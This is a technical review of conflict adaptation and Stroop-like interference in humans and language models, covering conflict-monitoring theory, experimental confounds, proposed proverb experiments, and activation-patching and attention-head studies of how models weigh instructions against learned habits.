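Gratton, Coles and Donchin (1992), in *Optimizing the Use of Information*, found the effect in the flanker task, where neighbouring letters interfered less after an incongruent trial than after a congruent one. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, report that after an incongruent trial, people responded faster and more accurately to incongruent displays but more slowly and less accurately to congruent ones. This would happen if people focused more narrowly on the central letter, because the neighbours would then interfere less when they conflict with it and help less when they agree.

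Two letters identify each combination of trials, with the previous trial first, so CI is an incongruent trial that follows a congruent one. With mean response times,

conflict adaptation = (CI − CC) − (II − IC).

The first bracket is the congruency effect after congruent trials and the second is the effect after incongruent trials. Suppose the means are 420 milliseconds for CC, 500 for CI, 435 for IC and 480 for II. The congruency effect falls from 80 to 45 milliseconds, so conflict adaptation is 35 milliseconds.

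All four means are necessary. If IC were 400 milliseconds instead of 435, II would still be 20 milliseconds faster than CI, but the congruency effect would be 80 milliseconds in both cases. An incongruent trial would then have made people faster on the next trial, whether congruent or incongruent, without changing how much conflict slowed them. With log-probability margins, where a higher score is better, the formula becomes (CC − CI) − (IC − II).

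Gratton and colleagues explained the effect by expectation. They proposed that people first process the whole display, then focus on the target, and rely on whichever phase they expect to be more useful. In four experiments, changing people's expectations about the neighbouring letters changed the size of the interference effect. Their explanation does not require the brain to detect conflict.

### The conflict-monitoring theory

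Botvinick and colleagues wanted to explain how the brain determines when it needs more control, without assuming an inner supervisor that already knows. They proposed that one system detects conflict between competing processes and that other systems respond by strengthening control. Brain imaging suggested that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, detects the conflict.

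They defined conflict as the simultaneous activation of representations that inhibit each other, such as the responses "red" and "blue". For one pair of responses with activations a₁ and a₂, their measure is proportional to

a₁ × a₂.

If both activations are 0.5, the product is 0.25. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.09, so the evenly matched pair produces almost three times as much conflict. If only one response is active, there is no conflict. The measure does not depend on which response is correct, so a habitual response that is much more active than the alternative produces little conflict even when it is an error.

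Conflict on one trial then changes the strength of control on the next:

C(t + 1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)[αE(t) + β].

Here C(t) is the strength of control on trial t, E(t) is the total conflict on that trial, and α and β convert conflict into control. The value of λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the earlier control carries over.

In the simulation of the flanker task, λ was 0.5 and C set how much attention went to the central letter, out of a total of 3 for three positions. Suppose C is 1.5 and a high-conflict trial makes the square bracket 2.5. Control rises to 2.0, which leaves 0.5 for each neighbouring position. If a low-conflict trial instead makes the bracket 1.1, control falls to 1.3 and each neighbouring position gets 0.85. The simulation reproduced the pattern that Gratton and colleagues had found.

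This success shows that such a mechanism could produce the effect, but not that it does so in people. However, some independent evidence fits the theory. In a brain-imaging study by Carter and colleagues, incongruent Stroop trials activated the anterior cingulate cortex more strongly and produced more interference when they were rare.

### Repeated features and learned pairings

The most damaging objection concerns the features that repeat between consecutive trials. In a Stroop task with only red and blue, an incongruent trial that follows "red" in blue ink must be either the same item or "blue" in red ink, so II trials either repeat both features or swap them. CC trials repeat both or change both. CI and IC trials always repeat exactly one feature, as when "red" in red ink precedes "red" in blue ink.

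Exact repetitions are easy because people can give the same response again. Partial repetitions may be hard for a reason proposed by Hommel and colleagues: people store the features of an event together, so a repeated word brings back a colour that is now wrong. Suppose congruent trials would otherwise take 450 milliseconds and incongruent ones 500. An exact repetition saves 40 milliseconds and occurs on half of the CC and II trials, while a partial repetition adds 10 milliseconds to every CI and IC trial. Then

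(510 − 430) − (480 − 460) = 60 milliseconds.

The usual calculation would give 60 milliseconds of conflict adaptation although nobody had adjusted their control.

Mayr, Awh and Laurey (2003), in *Conflict adaptation effects in the absence of executive control*, concluded on these grounds that the evidence for conflict adaptation needed reassessment. According to *Effects of conflict in cognitive control*, they found the effect only when people had to repeat their previous response. But Bugg (2008) points out that if the exact repetitions are removed from a two-choice task, all the remaining II trials are complete swaps, in which people must respond to the letter they have just ignored. People are particularly slow on such trials, which could hide real conflict adaptation.

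Adding more colours avoids compulsory swaps but can introduce contingencies, the learned pairings of words and colours that Lorentz and colleagues measured. *The heterogeneous world of congruency sequence effects* explains that most researchers who add colours still make half the trials congruent, so each word predicts its own colour. If people rely more on the word after a trial in which it predicted the colour correctly, the congruency effect will be larger after congruent trials even if people aren't responding to conflict.

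*Contingency and congruency switch in the congruency sequence effect* (Schmidt, 2014) also discusses a possible cost of switching between congruent and incongruent trials. A cost of 15 milliseconds on every CI and IC trial would produce 30 milliseconds of apparent adaptation. *Is conflict adaptation an illusion?* (Schmidt, Notebaert and Van Den Bussche, 2015) adds regularities in timing and in the order of trials to the list of possible confounds.

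The effect still appears under better controls. Schmidt and Weissman (2014), in *Congruency Sequence Effects without Feature Integration or Contingency Learning Confounds*, found it in two experiments that excluded both repeated features and contingencies. This result is more convincing because Schmidt was a leading critic of the standard interpretation. Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues (2014), in *The Congruency Sequence Effect 3.0*, also found the effect in controlled versions of the colour-word Stroop, picture-word Stroop and flanker tasks.

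Braem and colleagues recommended designs of this kind in 2019. *Conflict adaptation in a confound-minimized face-word Stroop task* describes a simple one that alternates between two pairs of colours. Odd-numbered trials might use only red and blue, and even-numbered trials only yellow and green, so no word or ink can repeat from one trial to the next. The word "red" appears equally often in red and blue, so half the trials are congruent and the word does not predict the ink. The design cannot remove a cost of switching between congruent and incongruent trials, because every CI and IC trial involves such a switch.

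*Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, a 2026 review, describes the sequence effect as particularly reliable but still lists expectation, learning and shifts of attention as possible explanations. The effect is therefore much better established than the claim that conflict causes it.

### Proportion congruency

Control can also change over a whole list. The proportion congruency effect is a larger congruency effect in lists where most trials are congruent. The usual interpretation of the list-wide version, given in *Impaired proactive cognitive control in Parkinson's disease*, is that people anticipate conflict in mostly incongruent lists and keep control high throughout, even for new items. They also respond more slowly to congruent trials in these lists, as they do after a single incongruent trial.

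Botvinick and colleagues simulated a related 1992 experiment by Tzelgov, Henik and Berger. Congruent and incongruent words were equally common in every list, but neutral trials made up 25, 50 or 75 percent of the list. Interference was largest when most trials were neutral, while facilitation hardly changed. A change in how well the words predicted the ink colors cannot easily explain this result, because the balance of congruent and incongruent words was constant. The simulation reproduced the result with a λ of 0.95, so each trial contributes only 5 percent of the next control value and the influence of conflict builds up gradually.

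In the item-specific version, some words are mostly congruent and others mostly incongruent within the same list. People cannot prepare because they do not know which word will come next. They might increase their control when they recognise a word that usually conflicts, or they might just have learned its usual colour. If "green" appears in yellow ink on 75 percent of trials and in green on the rest, a person who reads "green" can usually guess the ink correctly by saying "yellow". If it appears equally often in four inks, including green, 75 percent of its trials are still incongruent but the word no longer predicts the answer.

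Learning of this kind can mask the effects of control. *A spatial version of the Stroop task for examining proactive and reactive control* uses arrows whose direction agrees or conflicts with their position on the screen. In its item-specific experiment, contingency learning affected response times so much that the effect of control appeared only in error rates. For list-wide effects, the solution is to use two sets of items. Inducer items make the list mostly congruent or mostly incongruent, and diagnostic items, half of them congruent in both lists, measure the congruency effect. Braem and colleagues also advised choosing inducers that leave no useful pairings to learn. The arrow experiments found evidence of control without this precaution, though taking it might have strengthened the evidence.

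In a language model, copying from the context could produce an item-specific effect. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, found that when a token repeats, several open models assign the highest probability to the token that followed it before. This tendency fell substantially when the researchers removed induction heads, the parts of the network that do this copying, but not when they removed random heads. If "green" has led to the answer "yellow" several times in a prompt, the model may answer "yellow" again without increasing its control over reading.

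### Hu's test of 13 vision-language models

Only one published experiment appears to have tested a language model for conflict adaptation in this sense. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, gave a two-word Stroop task to 13 open models from the Gemma, InternVL, Molmo and Qwen families. Each image contained two coloured words, side by side or one above the other. The instructions were to name the two ink colours in order, in exactly two words, and not to read the words themselves.

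The words and inks came from six colours, and no colour used in the first word, as either its name or its ink, appeared in the second. This gives 30 CC, 120 CI, 120 IC and 360 II images for each arrangement. Because no colours repeated, the objection that Mayr, Awh and Laurey raised does not apply. Contingencies are not a problem either, because each image was a separate prompt.

Hu measured the log-probability of the correct second colour. It was higher for II images than for CI images in 12 of the 13 models, and the arrangement of the words made no meaningful difference. If each model were equally likely to favour either condition, the chance that 12 or more would favour II is less than 0.2 percent. This calculation assumes the models are independent, but they come from only four families.

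The exception was Qwen2.5 VL 72B, which showed the opposite pattern. Hu suspects a ceiling effect, since this model and a smaller Qwen model with 32 billion parameters both named every colour correctly. But a ceiling effect would explain a missing difference better than a reversed one, and the smaller model showed the usual pattern despite its perfect accuracy.

Hu then analysed InternVL 3.5 4B with transcoders, tools that break a network's activity into many features. Hu calls a group of features that are active together a supernode. The supernodes for the word "red" and the colour red partly overlapped in early and late layers. The word had more features than the colour in the early layers and fewer in the late ones, which Hu compares with the greater automaticity of reading in people. Hu also subtracted average activity on CI images from average activity on II images and found another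 supernode, in layers 24 and 25, that was more active after an incongruent first word.

Hu tested whether this supernode mattered by ablating it, or setting its features to zero while the model ran. The table shows the errors on the second word, with counts calculated from the percentages and the number of images.

| Images | Errors before ablation | Errors after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| CI | 17.5% (21 of 120) | 59.2% (71 of 120) |
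| II | 2.5% (9 of 360) | 20.8% (75 of 360) |

Ablation had little effect when the second word was congruent. The features therefore seem to help the model name an ink colour when the word conflicts with it.

The ablation is much weaker evidence that the supernode causes the sequence effect. If it did, removing the supernode should have brought the two error rates closer together, but the gap between CI and II grew from 15.0 to 38.4 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, the gap shrank only slightly, from 2.1 to 1.7. After ablation, the model also sometimes gave "ink" as the second colour, which it had never done before. The features were active in many unrelated texts, and Hu concludes that they probably serve general functions. The paper does not report ablating an equally large set of other features, which would help show how specific the damage is.

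### Other explanations for Hu's result

The behavioural result also has several explanations. In an ordinary Stroop task, people finish one trial before they see the next. Hu's models received both words at once, so the result may reflect a difference between II and CI images as a whole. For example, an image in which neither word matches its ink may look more like a typical Stroop test. The existing images allow a simple check. If an incongruent second word also improves the model's first answer, that improvement cannot be an adjustment to an earlier trial.

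II images also contain four colours, whereas CI images contain three because the first word and its ink share one. The extra colour gives the model another possible wrong answer. If it affects performance by competing with the correct answer, it should make II images harder, so this mismatch probably reduced the effect that Hu found.

A larger problem is that the headline comparison uses only CI and II, half of the formula for conflict adaptation. An incongruent first word could improve the second answer whether or not the second word conflicts. Adding the other two conditions would not settle the matter on Hu's scale, because log-probabilities have a ceiling at zero. Suppose each correct answer has one rival, and an incongruent first word adds exactly 1 nat to the margin in every case:

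| Condition | Margin (nats) | Log-probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 5 | −0.007 |
| CI | 1 | −0.313 |
| IC | 6 | −0.002 |
| II | 2 | −0.127 |

Measured in margins, conflict adaptation is (5 − 1) − (6 − 2) = 0. Measured in log-probabilities, it is about 0.18, because congruent trials have almost no room to improve. This is what Wagenmakers and colleagues call a removable interaction. Gratton and colleagues found a pattern that would be more convincing, in which performance is better on II than on CI and worse on IC than on CC. No change of scale can remove that crossing.

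Hu also grants that conflict may help models understand the task. A correct answer to an incongruent first word gives the model an example in its context that fits only ink naming, whereas a correct answer to a congruent one fits reading too. Hu co-wrote the n-back study that found some models doing the wrong task.

Such clarification is plausible because a single solved item also raised the largest PaLM model's score on Memo Trap. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) cites evidence that examples can improve a model's performance even when their answers are wrong, so part of the benefit may come from seeing the format or the kind of answer expected rather than from learning a rule.

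A model may also persist with the kind of response it has already given. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) kept the final question fixed and varied the earlier conversation. Llama 3.1 tended to refuse again after refusing and to flatter the user again after flattering, but it showed little tendency to repeat factual errors. Similarly, a model that has answered against the word once may be more likely to do so again.

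Newer work has not resolved these questions. *CogBattery* used trial sequences from human experiments but reports no comparison based on the previous trial. The published summaries of the PNAS Nexus study give only overall accuracy for its mixed lists.

### A text experiment with a clear neutral trial

Separating adaptation from clarification requires a previous trial that makes the task clear without causing much conflict, which the proverb items can supply. The instruction would be to end every sentence with the word in brackets. Each conversation would contain a previous trial, its correct answer and a test trial, such as "Honesty is the best [medicine]".

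The answer to the previous trial would be the same word in all three conditions:

- **Congruent:** "Time is [money]". The answer "money" fits both the instruction and the habit of completing proverbs, so it does not clarify the task.
- **Neutral:** "The painter sketched the [money]". The answer almost certainly comes from the brackets, because few people would choose it freely, but no single familiar ending competes with it.
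- **Incongruent:** "Knowledge is [money]". The answer can only come from the brackets, and "power" competes with it.

The researcher would write the correct answer into the conversation as the model's own turn, so that mistakes on the previous trial could not affect the results. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, also inserted answers as the model's own turns, in 22 open models. For example, a model might read that it had answered "Yes" or "No" to "Is chess a sport?" and then have to say whether chess is physically demanding. The inserted answer shifted the next one, although the models were not asked to be consistent. Carry-over between answers therefore occurs without a Stroop-like conflict, so there is good reason to keep the previous answer the same in every condition.

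The four proverb pairs from the earlier example set would give 288 conversations if the two trials always came from different pairs, with 48 for each combination of previous and test trial. No ending would appear in both trials. That is enough to try out the procedure, but a real study would need many more pairs.

The score is the margin between the instructed and the alternative ending on the test trial. The table illustrates each explanation with invented margins. Each cell gives the congruency effect, which is the mean congruent margin minus the mean incongruent margin.

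| Previous trial | Conflict adaptation | Clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 9 − 2 = 7 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Neutral | 9 − 2 = 7 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| Incongruent | 8 − 4 = 4 | 9 − 4 = 5 |

Both explanations predict that an incongruent previous trial will help more than a congruent one when the test trial is incongruent, but they differ on the effect of a neutral previous trial. If the task only needed clarifying, the neutral trial should help as much as the incongruent one. If the model adapts to conflict, the neutral trial should help no more than the congruent one. A result in between would suggest that both processes contribute. Adaptation should also lower the margin on congruent test trials, because a model that gives less weight to familiar endings benefits less from them when they are correct.

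The neutral trial also tests for persistence. "The painter sketched the money" is an odd sentence, so a model that just keeps giving odd endings should benefit from it too. However, the researcher should check that the neutral sentence causes less conflict, because Botvinick and colleagues found high conflict in a simulation of a task where many completions compete and none dominates. An open-ended sentence could have the same effect.

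Researchers can make this check using the model's probabilities just before the previous trial's answer. They multiply the probability of the instructed word by that of the most probable competing word, as the theory does with activations. The match is only approximate because the model's probabilities must add up to one, while the theory's activations need not.

If conflict drives the effect, incongruent previous trials with a high product should help more than those with a low product. If previous trials help by clarifying the task instead, the product should make no difference, because "Knowledge is [money]" shows what the task is no matter how strongly "power" competes.

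Another test would be to put three congruent trials between the earlier trial and the test trial. With the λ of 0.5 from the flanker simulation, a trial's influence halves with each trial that follows, so three more trials would reduce it to an eighth. The influence of a clear example should shrink less, because the example is still in the context. But a slow decline would not rule out adaptation, because the Stroop simulation used a λ of 0.95, which also produces a slow decline.

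### Resetting or keeping the context

The proposed experiment needs to keep the context between trials, whereas most tests of interference should reset it. A useful check is to score the same test trials in new conversations and label each one by the trial that would have preceded it in the experiment. If a sequence effect still appears, the items are unbalanced or the software has retained earlier text.

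Several studies use parts of this approach, but none of them measures conflict adaptation. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) compares independent requests with a memory condition in which the prompt includes the model's previous trials. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) asks the same final question in a fresh conversation, after a neutral exchange, and after the full history. *Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers after two kinds of preparatory trial and puts three filler trials between tests to limit carry-over.

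A complete version of the proverb experiment would present each test trial in four contexts:

| Context before the test trial | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| Only the instruction | The congruency effect without any previous trial |
| An unrelated exchange of similar length | The effect of having any earlier conversation |
| A previous trial, with the answer in the model's own turn | The effect of a trial the model appears to have completed |
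| The same trial and answer inside the user's message | The effect of the same information as an example |

The version with only the instruction shows which kind of previous trial causes the difference. Suppose the congruency effect is 7 nats after a congruent trial and 4 after an incongruent one. If the effect is also 7 without a previous trial, the incongruent trial has reduced it. If it is 4, the congruent trial has increased it, perhaps by making the model more likely to complete proverbs in the usual way. Human experiments rarely allow this comparison, because participants remember the previous trial.

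The last two versions contain the same information. If an example in the user's message works as well as a trial in the model's own turn, the model does not need to have performed the earlier trial to benefit from it. That would favour clarification, although a model could in principle register conflict while processing someone else's example.

In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), models were asked to reconsider in the same conversation as their first answer, so any improvement could have come from the request or from the conversation history. The paper's suggested control puts the original question and the request together in a new conversation. A researcher who reminds a model of the rule after an incongruent trial would need the same control.

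The results may also depend on the system prompt, the general instructions at the start of a conversation. In one of Armstrong's models, changing only this prompt reversed the sign of the internal circuit that carries the influence of an earlier answer. Researchers who find a sequence effect under one system prompt should therefore test for it under several.

The same comparison works for whole lists. A list of mostly incongruent proverbs contains more clear examples than a list of mostly congruent ones, so clarification could produce a proportion congruency effect. A list of mostly neutral sentences would separate the explanations, because it offers clear examples with little conflict. Interference after such a list will be high if the model behaves like the people in the experiment by Tzelgov, Henik and Berger, and low if clear examples are enough to reduce it.

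## Tracing the competition inside the model

Scores from prompts show how strongly a habit influences an answer, but not how the instruction overcomes the habit. If a model's weights are public, a researcher can record the activity inside the network, change part of it and see how the answer is affected. Psychologists have no method this precise for people, but they do have simulated networks that perform the Stroop task, and these suggest what to look for in a language model.

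### Two pathways and a task unit

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, built a small network with one pathway for ink colours and another for words. Both pathways lead through intermediate units to the same two responses, "red" and "green". They trained the network on words ten times as often as on colours, so the connections in the word pathway became stronger. They did not present a word and an ink colour together until the test.

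Two further units represent the instructions to name the colour and to read the word. They work by changing how sensitive a pathway is. A unit with net input x has the activation

1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

which changes quickly when x is near zero and hardly at all when x is far from it. Each intermediate unit has a built-in input of about −4, so it barely responds on its own. The active task unit adds 4 to every intermediate unit in its pathway, which makes them responsive without favouring either colour.

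Suppose the word "green" appears in red ink and the instruction is to name the colour. In the trained network, the connection from an ink to its intermediate unit has a strength of 2.20, and the one from a word has a strength of 2.63. The task unit cancels the −4 in the colour pathway only, so the inputs are

colour: 2.20 − 4 + 4 = 2.20, an activation of 0.90,

word: 2.63 − 4 = −1.37, an activation of 0.20.

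Without the task unit, the colour's activation would be only 0.14. The word would then be ahead even at this stage.

The rest of the example assumes that the other unit in each pathway receives the opposite signal, and that the connections to the responses have invented strengths of 1.5 for colours and 2.5 for words. The colour pathway then pushes towards "red" by 1.5 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 1.20, and the word pathway pushes towards "green" by 2.5 × (0.20 − 0.00) = 0.50. The net input to "red" is 0.70, which gives an activation of 0.67. The table shows the activation of the correct response in each condition.

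| Task | Neutral | Incongruent | Congruent | Interference | Facilitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the colour | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Read the word | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The example has the main features of the human results. Words affect colour naming more than colours affect reading, and interference in colour naming is larger than facilitation because the activation curve flattens towards the top. With both task units off, the word would contribute 0.50 and the colour 0.21, so the network would favour "green". The full model, which also simulates response times, reproduced the same pattern.

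Control in this model makes the weaker pathway more responsive and leaves the stronger one at its resting level, so some of the stronger pathway's signal still gets through. However, Cohen and colleagues assumed that some other system had already interpreted the instruction and switched on the right task unit, which is much of what researchers want to explain in a language model.

A later account gives a reason for having two systems at all. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, trained a pair of networks together. One produces a default policy, meaning a set of probabilities for each possible response in each situation, and the other produces a control policy that can override it. Training maximised

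expected reward − λ × (complexity of the default + departure of control from the default),

where λ sets how much the two costs matter. The default network could have used the ink and the instruction, but complexity was costly and reading was the more frequent task, so it learned to respond to the word alone. An earlier version of the work, *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2023), reports that the control policy departed furthest from the default on incongruent colour-naming trials, and that the size of the departure closely followed the simulated response times.

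The departure is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the possible responses, where p is a response's probability under control and q is its probability under the default. Suppose the only responses are "red" and "green", and the default gives "green" a probability of 0.95 while control gives "red" 0.95. The departure is 0.95 × log(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.95), or about 2.65 nats. It is zero on a congruent trial where the two policies agree.

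A researcher could calculate the same quantity from a language model's next-word probabilities with and without the instruction. The calculation would need a neutral comparison, because an instruction to end "The painter sketched the" with "money" also changes the probabilities greatly. A large value would show that the instruction had changed the output, but not that the change had been difficult for the model to make.

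### What a transformer has instead

A transformer has no unit set aside for the task. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

state after a layer = state before + attention output + MLP output.

The attention output comes from several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, processes each position separately. An instruction such as "end with 'heavy'" is a few tokens near the beginning of the prompt, so it can influence the last word only if attention carries its information to the final position.

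Some work has found something closer to a task unit. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes how Minder and colleagues fine-tuned language models to choose between the prompt and their prior knowledge. In one layer, they found a single direction in the model's internal state that controlled this choice. Moving the state along that direction continuously adjusted how much the model relied on each source. Like a task unit, the direction selects a source of answers without specifying the answer. But the models had received extra training on this choice, so the result does not establish that an ordinary model follows instructions in the same way.

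### Activation patching

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal states matter to an answer. The researcher first runs the neutral prompt and saves the model's states. During a run of the conflict prompt, the researcher replaces the states at chosen positions in one layer with the saved ones, and the model computes the remaining layers as usual. The effect on the margin between the two answers is

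recovery = (patched margin − conflict margin) / (neutral margin − conflict margin).

If the margin is 5 nats in the neutral prompt, 3 in the conflict prompt and 4.8 after patching, recovery is 1.8/2, or 0.9. A value of 1 means the patch removed the interference completely, and a negative value means the patch increased it.

Wang used this method on the antonym items from the redefinition experiment, in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. In the item that redefines "small", the target is "big" and the distractor is "tiny". Wang patched three positions: the word being defined, the target word in the definition, and the defined word when it reappears in the question. The table compares patching all three with patching the best pair of positions in the same layer.

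| Model | Layer | Recovery, three positions | Recovery, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 15 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 3 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1.06 | 0.87 |

Part of this success is built into the method. The best pair of places to patch was always the two where the familiar word appears, which are the only places where the prompts differ. Patching them in an early layer is almost the same as replacing "small" with the neutral word, which would remove the conflict. In three of the five models, the best layer was 2 or 3.

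The third position is more informative because its token, "big", is the same in both prompts, so its state differs only because of the words before it. Patching it along with the other two positions improved recovery by 0.11 to 0.36. Wang chose the layer that suited the three-position patch, which could have exaggerated this advantage. But when Wang chose the layer using some items and measured recovery on others, the advantage still averaged between 0.11 and 0.39.

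Wang then tested whether the state at "big" had to come from the same item. Wang kept the two patches at the familiar word matched but took the state at the target word from the neutral prompt of a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model, and average recovery was negative in every model.

The separate scores of the two answers help explain the failure. A model computes a score for each word, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between two words' logits equals their log-probability margin. The table shows how far each patch moved each answer's logit from its value in the conflict prompt.

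| Model | Target, matched patch | Distractor, matched patch | Target, donor patch | Distractor, donor patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.4 | −3.1 | −12.8 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −7.0 | −11.1 | −16.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.2 | −3.7 | −8.0 | −6.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | −1.8 | −5.6 | −16.9 | −8.0 |
| OLMo-1B | −1.4 | −3.4 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

The donor patch lowered the habitual answer's logit even more than the matched patch did, but it still failed because the instructed answer's logit fell further. A researcher who looked only at the habitual answer would have thought the donor patch worked better. Some of these falls may be general shifts, since subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Such shifts don't affect the difference between the target and distractor logits.

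Egner and Hirsch (2005) found in a brain-imaging experiment that people resolved conflict by amplifying the brain's response to relevant information, not by inhibiting its response to irrelevant information. Wang's donor results fit the idea that the relevant answer needs support, but the matched patch didn't amplify that answer. In four of the five models, the target's logit either barely rose or fell slightly, and the margin recovered because the distractor's logit fell more. The comparison with human control is also limited because the patch is the researcher's intervention and removes the source of the conflict, so it doesn't show how the model would resolve the conflict by itself.

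The donor result also has a simpler possible explanation. A donor item usually has a different target, so its patch may replace the state for "big" with one for "cold". "Big" would then lose support because the model no longer had that word in the definition. Wang points out that one would need a donor with the same target to show that the link between "small" and "big" matters.

Wang patched only antonym items that already showed interference, all in a single wording. Antonyms are also the one kind of redefinition for which prior strength did not predict interference, so the patching results cannot explain why stronger habits interfere more with the other kinds.

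Matched proverb prompts would avoid some of these problems. In the incongruent prompt, the model must end "Honesty is the best" with "medicine", and in the neutral one it must end "Kindness is the best" with the same word. A neutral donor like this is easy to make, because the instruction can assign "medicine" to another sentence too. If "Honesty" and "Kindness" take the same number of tokens, every position lines up. The researcher could then patch activations from the neutral prompt into the proverb prompt at only the final word, "best", one layer at a time. Patching an early layer should do little, because "best" has not yet received much information from "Honesty". The layer at which recovery begins to rise would show roughly where the proverb's influence reaches "best". Patching in the other direction would test whether the same states are enough to create interference.

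### Heads that favour remembered or copied answers

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, looked for the parts of the network that move the information, which patching whole positions does not identify. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the remembered answer is "Apple" and the answer in the prompt is "Google". They worked mainly with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, which ranked the answer in the prompt above the remembered one 96 percent of the time.

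Ortu and colleagues converted the output of each attention head into scores for the two answers. A few heads in the later layers strongly favoured "Google", and two others accounted for almost 70 percent of all the heads' support for "Apple". Surprisingly, these two also attended mainly to the word "Google". They helped the remembered answer, "Apple", mainly by lowering the score of the copied answer, "Google". When the researchers disabled both heads, the share of remembered answers fell from 4.13 to 0.65 percent. When they instead multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, changing two of the model's 33,264 attention values, the share rose to 50 percent.

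This is almost the reverse of the network built by Cohen and colleagues, where control strengthens the weaker answer. It also differs from an interference task, because strengthening the heads here favors the remembered answer over the one in the prompt. It is doubtful that GPT-2 was following an instruction when it answered "Google".

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They replaced "Redefine" with other openings, such as "Fact Check" and "Review". GPT-2 still gave the remembered answer only 2 to 6 percent of the time, and slightly less often after "Fact Check" than after "Redefine". But when they replaced the repeated sentence with a question, "What company developed iPhone?", it gave the remembered answer about half the time. With the original prompts, the model had apparently been completing the repeated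 sentence by copying what it had just seen. Copying is also a habit, so those prompts set one habit against another, much as Resisting Correction does.

Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the main findings about attention heads in GPT-2 and in the larger Pythia 6.9B. They also found that over half the prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and that many of the product names contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". A model can copy "Honda" from such a prompt without recalling the fact. The change to the two heads worked best on these topics, and in most other categories the copied answer still beat the recalled one.

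In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, changing the most influential heads raised the share of remembered answers only from 15 to 22 percent. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether the mechanism is spread over more heads or the method of reading scores from individual heads is less reliable in this model.

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that such a competition exists, but not that fixed heads control it. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) found the competition across different prompt openings and sentence structures, and suggests that strengthening particular heads would probably not raise factual recall in general. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues in which "context heads" and "memory heads" could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. The combined effect of several interventions was also not simply the sum of their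 separate effects. A map of heads made with one set of prompts may therefore be wrong for another set.

Studies point more consistently to the late layers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examined conflicts between two memorised facts and found that the influential heads were in the last layers, and that intervening on selected heads worked better than intervening on whole layers. In models that accept images, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) traced the outcome to a small set of heads in the upper layers. Attention favoured what the picture showed, while the MLPs reinforced what the model had learned in training. This division looks a little like the two pathways of the Stroop network, but attention and MLPs both operate in every layer and add to the same residual stream.

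None of these studies both gave the model a clear instruction to override a habit and included matched neutral prompts. Hu's ablation experiment with coloured words came closer, although the features it removed probably had general uses. For proverbs, a researcher would need to find the influential heads with one set of sayings and test them on another. They would also want to check whether disabling the heads affects neutral prompts, since a head that only carries the instructed word forward would matter there too.

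### Is the default automatic?

Ren and Wang use a framework from Shiffrin and Schneider in which an automatic process is fast, starts in response to the stimulus and resists interference, while a controlled process is slower, depends on context and is easily disrupted. Speed is of little use as a criterion for a language model, but the others can be tested.

Ren and Wang gave their repeated-word task to models and a version of it to people. Forty people classified words as living or nonliving, using ten of the 182 words the models had sorted. Their average response time fell from 648 milliseconds at the first presentation to 539 at the fourth, and the benefit shrank as more words came between repetitions. Repetition never worsened people's performance. The table compares their results with those of the models.

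| Test | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a word | Large benefit in all 7 | Smaller benefit in most of the 8, harm in 2 | Benefit |
| More words in between | No loss of benefit | Benefit usually shrinks | Benefit shrinks |
| Removing earlier answers | Small benefit remains | Repetition hurts in 7 of 8 at every gap | Not reported |
| Reversing the answer labels | Clear benefit remains in 3 of 7 | No clear benefit in any | Not reported |

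A second task produced the same three profiles. The models completed sentences that only weakly suggested a target word, such as "rash" for something a patient might show a doctor. By the fourth presentation, the target's log-probability had risen by 2.11 to 4.12 nats in base models and by 0.61 to 1.85 in instruction-tuned ones. Thirty-eight people produced the target 11.2 percent of the time without having seen it, 28.4 percent after one exposure and 41.7 percent after three. Their benefit from earlier exposures again faded with distance.

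To find the cause, Ren and Wang ranked attention heads by how well their attention to a word's earlier appearances predicted the benefit of repetition, then disabled the top ten. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, the benefit fell from 6.89 to 2.62 nats, whereas disabling ten random heads left it at 6.12. In the instruction-tuned version, disabling the top heads changed it only from 2.05 to 1.97. So the base model relies on these heads to use earlier appearances, while the instruction-tuned model either uses other heads or limits the influence of these ones later in the network.

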